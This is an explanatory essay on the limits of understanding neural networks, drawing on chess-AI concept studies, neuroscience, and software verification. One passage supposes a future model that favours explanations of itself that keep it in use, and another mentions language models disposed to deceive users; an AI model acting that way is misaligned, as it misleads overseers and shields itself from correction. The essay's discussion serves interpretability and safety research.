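Cheng's claim follows from Gödel's theorem only if we assume that a language model is a consistent formal system, and that understanding it means proving every truth about it. Language models contradict themselves, so the first assumption is doubtful. The second is far too strict, since by that standard nobody understands arithmetic. The theorem is also irrelevant when people try to understand a network, because they are not trying to understand themselves. Neuroscience is different because researchers use their brains to study the brain, as The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* points out.

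A better argument from self-reference is that a network whose weights cannot be compressed has no room to store a copy of all of them and still do anything else. But it could read them from a disk a few at a time, as a doctor can study brain scans without memorising every cell. The limit therefore applies only to holding a complete account in memory at once.

Cheng also considers using a larger system to explain a smaller one, but objects that someone would then have to explain the larger system, and so on without end. This regress starts only if we must understand an explainer before we can use its explanations, and usually we don't have to. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the mathematician's brain found it. Likewise, if a machine's explanation is that a certain attention head carries information about a later chess move, researchers can test it by switching off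 the head.

The regress is a real problem when people cannot check the explanation. If the explanation runs to a billion pages, or if the machine also chose the tests, people have to trust the machine, and then it matters whether anyone understands that machine.

### Concepts beyond the human mind

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds are closed to certain concepts, including those we would need to understand consciousness. The Transmitter compares us to an armadillo, which will never grasp mathematics however hard it studies. Critics called the view "mysterianism". In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) rejects the suggestion of mysticism and recalls an earlier name, "transcendental naturalism".

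McGinn also describes weaker versions. "Probabilistic mysterianism" holds that something is probably beyond us, and "modal mysterianism" holds only that it may be, for all we know. The modal version is hard to deny about neural networks, but it is no reason to stop studying them. A sceptic needs at least the probabilistic version, along with evidence that networks use concepts people cannot learn and that we need those concepts to find out what we want to know.

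In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel reject mysterianism about networks. They argue that we know how networks work because people designed and built them, and chose what they are for. In a reply, kripken (2026) agrees that people know a network's goal and its arithmetic, but says they often don't know the algorithm in between. Someone who learns that a chess program calculates only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four, but knowing that the program plays chess on a certain processor would not reveal that limit. Still, kripken sees no reason to think the algorithms are an unsolvable mystery.

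Evidence about whether networks use alien concepts is mixed. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond strongly to what AlphaZero represents, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, with 270 million weights. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones, whose representations they call "alien". However, the drop in accuracy shows only that the familiar concepts became harder to detect, and a person might still be able to learn whatever replaced them.

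### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn such concepts. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction along which the activations were consistently higher, or consistently lower, in the preferred continuation.

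This produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only a single position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. The earlier version studied some example positions and then had to find the best moves in new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further test removed 27.1% of the rest, because activations from grandmasters' games accounted for them about as well as those from AlphaZero's own games, or better.

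Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
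| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness mattered several moves later, when AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. A grandmaster called the idea behind this concept useful but "not natural". After studying the concept, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

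Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the evidence is weaker than their statistics suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The study didn't test whether training on random positions would have helped the grandmasters as much, although it made that comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero.

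The study makes a strong form of cognitive closure less plausible for chess, since people seem to have learned some ideas that are rare or absent in human games. It cannot show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the selection favoured concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network. The failures on five concepts might reflect too little study time or a real limit on what people can learn.

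The grandmasters may not have understood the concepts in a way they could explain. Schut and colleagues admit that the puzzles for a single concept have no obvious common feature. The players learned from examples, much as the network had, so some of what they learned may be tacit. They got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but nobody learned how its weights produce them.

### Understanding shared with other people and machines

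A group might understand a large network even if no single person can. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* criticises the habit of treating the limits of individual scientists as failures of science as a whole.

Sharing the work does not guarantee understanding, though. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Each would know only a thousandth of it, so everyone might miss a pattern spread across all the parts. Having access to the data does not guarantee understanding either. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, included hundreds of pictures of real people with insulting labels. Thousands of researchers built models with it before a few looked closely enough to object.

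A group understands a network, in the relevant sense, if its members can combine what they know to answer a question none of them could answer alone. For example, one team found Leela's look-ahead and another found its late bias toward safe moves. To explain why Leela rejected a winning sacrifice, someone has to know both findings and how they fit together.

A machine that answers questions about a network is a harder case. If it could reliably tell us what the network would do in any situation, we could predict the network's behaviour. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. If the machine also gave reasons that a person could use to work out a new case without its help, that person would have learned something about how the network works. If people couldn't follow the reasons, they would have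 only reliable answers.

This may be enough for some purposes. A safety inspector who needs to know whether a network has a dangerous property could rely on a well-tested machine, just as doctors rely on laboratory equipment they could not build. But the machine's errors would have to be rare and, ideally, unrelated to the network's. Sarkar imagines a future model that learns to favour explanations that help keep it in use, and asking such a model to explain itself or a closely related model would be a poor test.

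### Testing the limits

To test Hinton's remark, researchers could try to write a pedestrian detector as ordinary code, using only what they had learned by examining a trained network's internals. If the code came close to the network's accuracy, people would have stated knowledge that once seemed impossible to state. If every attempt was far less accurate than the network, while the same approach worked on simpler tasks, the case for tacit knowledge would be stronger. A similar success with a language model would refute Cheng's conclusion, but failure would not make the proof valid.

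The argument based on Gödel's theorem needs a new theorem to support it, and no experiment can substitute for one. The new theorem would have to apply to finite networks and to an explainer outside the network, and it would have to concern something people want to know.

Testing for cognitive closure would require a larger version of the AlphaZero study. Some players would study AlphaZero's concepts while others spent the same time on equally difficult positions chosen at random. Both groups would take the same final test. The players would have months instead of a few sessions, and could play against AlphaZero to learn why their own ideas fail. The researchers would include concepts that were hard to teach to another network. If some concepts remained out of reach for every player, however the researchers taught them, this would support probabilistic mysterianism, at least for those concepts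 and methods. The players should also have to explain each concept to someone who had not seen the examples. If that person improved too, the knowledge would no longer be tacit.

Researchers could test machines that explain networks by building networks with known mechanisms and hiding the details from both the machine and its users. The users would then predict the effects of new interventions, first with only the machine's forecasts of the network's behaviour and then with its explanations too. Some of the explanations should be deliberately false. If users predicted better with the true explanations and caught most of the false ones, they would be doing more than trusting the machine.

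## What does the study of brains show?

Neuroscientists were asking whether people could understand networks of neurons long before anyone trained a large artificial one, and many are doubtful. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* collects answers from 12 leading neuroscientists. One wonders whether we can fully understand anything we didn't make, and another says that people can always ask more detailed questions. Both doubts apply equally to trained networks, whose weights nobody chose. The evidence from neuroscience is harder to apply to these networks, because much of what holds neuroscientists back is the difficulty of measuring a living brain.

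### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided that difficulty by studying the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's video game console. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches), and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They recorded every transistor and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

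One of these methods is the lesion study, which disables part of a brain to find out what that part does. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
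| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be misleading to call some of the 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that circuit while starting up.

Other methods also produced results that looked like discoveries. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as some brain cells respond to light, but the five that Jonas and Kording present had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types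 by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers in use, affect its accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

None of this came close to what electrical engineering students learn about the chip. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. Those parts consist of smaller circuits such as adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

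People do understand the chip, so the failure counts against the methods, as Jonas and Kording conclude. A set of methods can therefore fail on a system that people can understand, even with complete data about it.

A sceptic could answer that people understand the chip only because they designed it. Jonas and Kording partly concede this when they say that knowing processors contain adders would have helped, because they could then have looked for them. Their study therefore doesn't show that anyone could discover an unfamiliar design from recordings alone. Nanda and colleagues' work on the adding network is better evidence that unfamiliar designs can be discovered, since nobody had designed that network's algorithm.

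The study also suggests how to improve lesion experiments. Jonas and Kording write that theirs would have been far more informative if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running. Researchers can control a neural network's inputs in a similar way. Jenner and colleagues transplanted activations in the chess network Leela between pairs of positions that differed by one small change, so the activations differed mainly in what they wanted to study. If they had only disabled parts of Leela and checked whether it still played well, they might have found parts that were necessary for good play without learning what those parts did, as with the *Donkey Kong* transistors.

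The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports that interventions on artificial networks sometimes tie a function to the wrong group of parts. Researchers have also changed a network's output in a specific way by altering weights outside the group identified as responsible in an earlier experiment.

### Lazebnik's radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) inspired Jonas and Kording. In it, Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells die, imagined colleagues trying to repair a broken radio that has about a hundred parts. They would buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would discover that the radio needs its aerial and name the aerial the Most Important Component. Another would find that some apparently identical radios work without the aerial but need a piece of graphite. The two would argue until someone found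 the switch that determines which part the radio uses.

These biologists could replace a part that was visibly burnt. They would probably fail if several parts were badly tuned, because a badly tuned part looks normal and is connected normally. A trained repairman could fix either fault. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives quantities, so anyone with the training can calculate what the circuit should do, while a biologist's diagram often shows only arrows between molecules. Lazebnik also rejects the excuse that cells are too complex, because how complex something seems depends on how well we understand it, and the inside of the radio would overwhelm an average biologist but not an engineer.

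Neural networks show that a precise language isn't enough to understand a system. A network's weights describe it as exactly as a circuit diagram describes a device, and researchers can use them to calculate every activation. But an engineer can also recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. Nobody has a comparable list of modules for trained networks, though researchers who study features and circuits are trying to make one.

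### The worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. The diagram has helped explain particular circuits, but it is a poor guide to how signals travel through the whole nervous system.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured those signals directly. In 113 worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording the responses of the others. They recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and tested 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs of head neurons. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 of the tested pairs, or 6%, were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

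They then simulated the responses expected from the wiring diagram. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger real ones. But across all pairs, the predicted strengths were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

Part of the problem is that the wiring diagram does not reliably show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. But even when Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, the predictions still matched the measurements poorly. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they are not directly connected to. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling, the diagram predicted responses somewhat better.

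*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" signalling by neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, and finds a dense network. Simulations don't always include it. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, for example, relates groups of neurons to the worm's behaviours but leaves out signals that travel outside the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates only a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards, stimulates each in turn, and compares the results with Randi and colleagues' map.

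### Models of the fruit fly

In 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A 2025 map of a male fly added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, for a total of about 166,000 neurons.

Models based on fly wiring have made some accurate predictions. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain using only the connections between neurons and the type of chemical each neuron was likely to release. Every model neuron followed the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they reached a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding movements if activated directly,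 and experiments on living flies supported these predictions.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's visual system using its wiring diagram and knowledge of one task, detecting motion. They knew how 64 types of cell connect, but not the cells' electrical properties or the strength of individual connections. They trained those unknown values, much as developers train an artificial network, until the model could detect motion. The model's predictions of neural activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

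The wiring diagram alone would not have been enough. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work showing that the same wiring can often produce many patterns of activity, though recordings from a few neurons may show which one occurs in the brain. Lappalainen and colleagues instead narrowed the possibilities by requiring the model to perform a task the fly performs. In Marr's terms, they used the task level to fill gaps at the implementation level.

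Artificial networks don't present the main obstacle found in the worm, because their weights include the strength and sign of every connection and no signals travel outside those connections. An accurate simulation is a major achievement for a fly, but it is only the starting point for understanding an artificial network, since anyone who has the weights can already run it. The fly models are more relevant to the sceptics' arguments when researchers use them to identify a small set of neurons that explains a behaviour such as feeding.

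### One rhythm from many circuits

Even complete measurements of one animal might not explain another. In lobsters and crabs, a small circuit that controls part of the stomach produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely this circuit must be tuned. They simulated it with three model neurons and seven connections. They paired each of 150 combinations of neurons with each of 135,000 combinations of connection strengths, which made 20,250,000 circuits.

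About four million of these circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. A stricter test used 15 measures of timing from 99 real lobsters, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, passed it. The circuits that passed included all 150 combinations of neurons. Two circuits produced almost the same rhythm, although every property the researchers compared differed between them by at least a factor of three.

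Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether such a collection of models can show how real circuits are built. But measurements in animals support the main claim. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, found considerable differences between individual crabs, including in the strength of two connections. *Differential Resilience to Perturbation of Circuits with Similar Performance*, an APS conference abstract, reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the circuit's important properties.

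This makes it risky to combine data from different animals, because a description of the average animal could be wrong about every real one. In a simplified example, suppose a rhythm appears only when the strengths of two connections multiply to 10. Strengths of 1 and 10 would work, and so would 10 and 1. But the average of these two circuits has strengths of 5.5 and 5.5, which multiply to about 30, so it would not produce the rhythm.

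Prinz and colleagues found that many different circuits produce the same behaviour. Researchers can tell these circuits apart by measuring their properties, so the result doesn't prevent them from explaining one trained network, whose weights they can read exactly. It makes it harder to apply that explanation to another network. Méloux and colleagues found a different problem, which is that many explanations fit a single network.

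General explanations are still possible if they describe what the working circuits have in common. Prinz and colleagues found that one connection was weak in 99.9% of the circuits that passed the strict test, as it is in real animals. The speed of the rhythm depended mainly on its pacemaker neuron. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* compared 100 models with different settings but similar output, and concluded that the rhythm tolerates changes to the connections better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes the whole range of settings for 31 parameters that fit the data, and uses it to study how a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another.

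Artificial networks vary in the same way. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks. Networks trained on harder tasks differed more in their weights but less in their patterns of activity over time. If this holds for larger systems, explanations based on activity may apply to more networks than explanations based on particular weights. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* found that networks trained on the same task switched between rhythms by different mechanisms, depending on their starting weights. A safety inspector who has examined one network can therefore rely on the result for exact copies, but not for a version retrained from scratch.

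### Yarkoni on how much people already know

In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018), Tal Yarkoni, a psychologist who has worked on brain imaging, thinks that people exaggerate how little they understand. Yarkoni observes that neuroscientists often say humanity knows almost nothing about the brain, yet many of them could talk for weeks about the region they study. When they say that nobody understands the brain, they often mean that they have questions they can't answer themselves. If people now know a thousandth of what there is to know about the brain, and that knowledge grows by 3.5% a year, it will be complete in about 200 years. Yarkoni expects that even then, individual neuroscientists would laugh at the suggestion that they understood the brain.

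One of Yarkoni's examples is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people rest and let their thoughts wander. Researchers know that its activity goes with remembering one's own past, imagining the future and thinking about oneself, but most would still say that nobody knows what the network does. Yarkoni thinks they want a single, coherent cause, and that there probably isn't one. The regions look like a unit because of how researchers measure them, and their activity has many different causes.

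In the talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni extends the complaint to artificial networks. Yarkoni is surprised that people who demonstrably know a great deal about these systems say they understand very little. Like Lillicrap and Kording, Yarkoni recommends concentrating on architecture and algorithms.

This is a good objection to the claim that people understand almost nothing about networks. But researchers may know many facts about a network without knowing the one they need, such as whether a language model is disposed to deceive its users. They can also give up on a simple answer too soon. For years, the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1 seemed to have no single function, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape.

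### Prediction against understanding

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that the models that best predict brain activity do the least to help people understand it. Brain–machine interfaces, for example, read activity from the part of the brain that controls movement and use it to move a cursor or robotic arm. An early method assumed that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction, and added up these directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron fired. If a neuron whose preferred direction is down fires strongly and one whose preferred direction is left fires moderately, anyone can see that the arm should move down and slightly to the left. The method's assumptions are partly false. Recurrent neural networks have since outperformed a more advanced method of the same simple kind, but people can't tell in this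 way what a recurrent network will do.

Models of vision developed in the same way. Simple models predicted how neurons respond to dots and bars of light but failed on natural scenes. Artificial networks did much better, and one trained only on responses to random flicker also predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

Chirimuuta uses a test from physics, in which a scientist understands a theory if they can recognise its general consequences without doing the exact calculation. She argues that the newer models would be harder to understand by this test even if researchers reverse-engineered them perfectly, because the resulting equations would have too many nonlinear terms for anyone to see what follows from them. She concludes that understanding often comes from simplified models that are, strictly speaking, false.

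The adding network shows that an accurate account can also be easy to reason with. Its weights look impossible to interpret, but the account based on five waves lets people predict the effect of removing one. This doesn't refute Chirimuuta, who claims the trade-off only for certain kinds of model. She expects it wherever simple functions approximate the system poorly. Whether they approximate large language models poorly is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one behaviour to another.

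A network can also predict well without having learned the simple law people hope to find in it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the gravitational force on each planet, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data. The network seems to have learned separate rules for particular cases, so someone who searched it for Newton's law would probably not find it.

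Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, an artificial neural network trained on brain activity from mice that were watching action films. It can predict how the neurons would respond to new images. Researchers then have two networks to explain instead of one, but the artificial one is much easier to experiment on.

### What full access changes

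| | Brains | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Maps show which neurons connect, but strengths and signs are often uncertain | Every weight is available exactly |
| Recording | Nearly every neuron in a worm's head, through an indirect signal and with the worm held still | Every activation, exactly |
| Intervention | Researchers can activate single neurons in small animals, with some variation in the effect | Researchers can set any activation or weight to any value |
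| Repetition | The same stimulus can produce different responses | With the same settings and random choices, a run can be repeated exactly |
| Copies | Every animal is different | Researchers can make any number of identical copies |
| History | Researchers know little of what shaped an animal's brain | Developers can keep the training data and earlier versions |

Outside researchers have this access only if the developer shares the network, and some companies do not. When researchers do have it, they cannot blame a failure to explain a language model on missing measurements, as they could with a brain if a chemical signal went undetected or a recording was noisy.

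Full access to a network does not answer most of the other sceptical arguments. It does not make a long explanation shorter, and the hardness theorems assume that the searcher can see every weight. A complete record of the activations also does not show how to divide them into meaningful features. Chirimuuta quotes the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who wrote in 2015 that researchers knew a network's connections, learning rule and entire training history, yet a meaningful understanding of how it worked "still eludes us".

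Researchers have full access to artificial networks, so failures to explain them are more worrying than failures to explain brains. But Jonas and Kording also had full access to a chip, and their methods failed to explain it even though people understand how it works. A failure counts as evidence that a network can't be understood only if the same methods have succeeded on systems of similar complexity whose workings are already known.

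### Experiments that would inform both fields

The worm could provide a strong test of whether people can understand a system that nobody designed. Researchers would measure the strength and sign of every connection, as well as the chemical signals that travel outside the wiring, then try to write a short account that predicts how the worm will respond to untried interventions. Success would weaken the objection that people understand the 6502 only because they designed it. If nothing shorter than a full simulation predicted the worm's responses well, sceptics would have an example with only 302 neurons, and missing data would no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

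Neuroscientists could also learn from a network whose mechanism is already known, such as one that adds hours on a clock. One team would try to find the mechanism while another gradually restricted what it could do, for example by hiding most of the neurons, adding noise or forbidding interventions. If the first team could still find the mechanism from noisy recordings of a few neurons, but not without interventions, neuroscientists would have a reason to invest in better ways to stimulate neurons rather than in larger recordings.

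Interpretability researchers could also try their methods on the simulated 6502 without being told what it is. If they found the registers and adders, this would be good evidence that their methods can uncover a layered design from the parts alone. If they instead reported *Donkey Kong* transistors, similar findings about language models would deserve less trust.

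## What does experience with large software show?

An engineer can learn what all 3,510 transistors of the 6502 do, but nobody can learn what every line of software on a modern computer does. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, passed 40 million lines in 2025. Reading it once, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take more than five working years, and its developers would have rewritten much of it in the meantime. Most developers know a few parts well and rely on short descriptions of the rest. Sceptics who argue that neural networks are too large for anyone to understand need to explain why this arrangement couldn't work for networks too.

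### Brooks on complexity that tools can't remove

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, distinguished the accidental complexity of software, which comes from tools such as machine code, from its essential complexity, which comes from the task. A payroll program, for example, must apply every tax rule and exception, whatever language it is written in. Brooks warned that a description that leaves out a program's complexity often leaves out its essence. Physicists can hope for a few simple laws, but many of the rules a program must follow are arbitrary, because people and institutions made them up.

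The distinction between accidental and essential complexity helps in understanding neural networks. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied only does addition, so nearly all its apparent complexity is accidental. The complexity of what a language model knows about balloons is mostly essential, and no tool will make a full description of it short.

Brooks also predicted that no single technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, and judged in 1995 that the prediction had held. Language models are now its most serious test. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) expects them to make proofs about programs practical while people concentrate on defining what "correct" means, which is the part of the work Brooks called essential.

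### Naur's dead programs

Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program's makers have an understanding of it that code and documents can't fully convey. He called this understanding a theory. Someone who has it can explain why each part is the way it is and how to change the program when people need something new.

One of Naur's examples was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. A second group set out to extend it, using the annotated code, long design notes and advice from the original group. Several of their proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and instead added patches that would have ruined its simplicity. The original group saw the problem immediately. Naur considered a program dead once the people who held its theory had dispersed, and thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone.

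Nobody has ever held such a theory of a trained network. But people can build a theory of a program by working on it, as well as inherit one from its original programmers. In 2019, fans of the game *Super Mario 64* published source code they had reconstructed from the cartridge. It compiles to the same bytes as the original game. Others have since moved the game to new machines and altered it. They may not know Nintendo's reasons for writing the code as it did, but they can do much of what Naur asked of someone with a theory.

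### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the plan to prove programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it elsewhere, but that proofs about programs would be too long and dull for anyone to do this. They also pointed out that people's wishes for a program are informal, so turning them into a formal specification must be an informal step that no proof can cover.

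They were right that hardly anyone would read the proofs, but a small program called a proof checker can check every step instead. Proofs written for a checker are often useless for teaching. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians can hardly learn why the theorem is true from those 13 million lines, although they can from the 129-page proof.

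Their point about specifications still stands, and it is a bigger problem for networks than for most software.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no general method can decide any nontrivial question about what programs do. "Nontrivial" means the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, and "what programs do" means their results rather than details such as code length.

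Suppose, for example, that someone had a perfect detector for programs that print "hello". For any program P, we can build a new program that first runs P with its output hidden and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" if and only if P finishes. We could therefore use the detector to determine whether any given program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. The same construction works for other properties.

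The theorem shows that no single method can give the right answer for all programs. It is still possible to prove that a particular program prints "hello", and most programs people care about are not built from puzzles like this. Tools can also answer "don't know" in hard cases, and programmers can write code in a way that makes proofs easier.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a network, because a pass always finishes and has only finitely many possible inputs of a given size. The hardness results described earlier still apply. Rice's theorem becomes relevant to an AI agent that can store unlimited notes and read them back, since such a system might be able to run any program.

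### A kernel that follows its specification

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few functions that need unrestricted access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does only what its specification allows. The figures below come from their paper and from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

| | seL4 in 2009 |
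|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 were verified, and 600 lines of assembly code |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages |
| Effort on the proof | About 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |
| Defects found in the C code | 16 through early use, then 144 through verification |

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what the kernel must do. For example, it allows the kernel to switch to any task that is ready to run. The executable specification adds the data structures and the exact procedure for choosing a task, and the C code implements that procedure efficiently. Klein and colleagues proved that every step of the C code matches a step that the executable specification allows, and that every step of the executable specification matches one that the abstract specification allows.

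Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that remain true whatever the kernel does. Some of them explain how the kernel can safely reuse memory. A program needs a permission, called a capability, to use any object, and the kernel keeps a family tree of capabilities. Every object in use has a capability, and a capability for an object inside a region of memory always descends from the capability for the whole region. If the region's capability has no descendants, nothing inside the region is in use, so the kernel can check one pointer instead of searching all of memory. A few statements like these about a network would help a safety inspector, because they explain why something works in every possible case.

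When both are written in the same notation, the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code. This reduction is useful, but it also supports Brooks, because even a carefully designed kernel has no one-page description that covers all its behaviour.

In 2009, the proof's assumptions included a correct compiler, correct assembly code, correct start-up code and working hardware. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, according to the seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof that secrets don't leak still doesn't cover leaks through timing. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code.

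The kernel's designers also made the proof easier. For example, they kept interrupts mostly off while the kernel runs and made 54 changes to the C code just to help with the proof. When they added a large set of features, checking the kernel again took another 1.5 to 2 person-years. Retraining a network can change every weight, so proofs about networks would have to take much less work to redo.

### Proofs written by language models

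Few people followed seL4's example, mainly because of the cost. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still describes verified code as too expensive for most production software. Exceptions include a verified privacy library in use at Amazon (Lean, 2026).

Language models are reducing the human work needed to verify software. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 7 billion weights that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. The model received the relevant definitions and previously proved results with each theorem, so people had already broken the problem into pieces.

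Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if they crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team converted the fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because there are more than 2 to the power 500 million of them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

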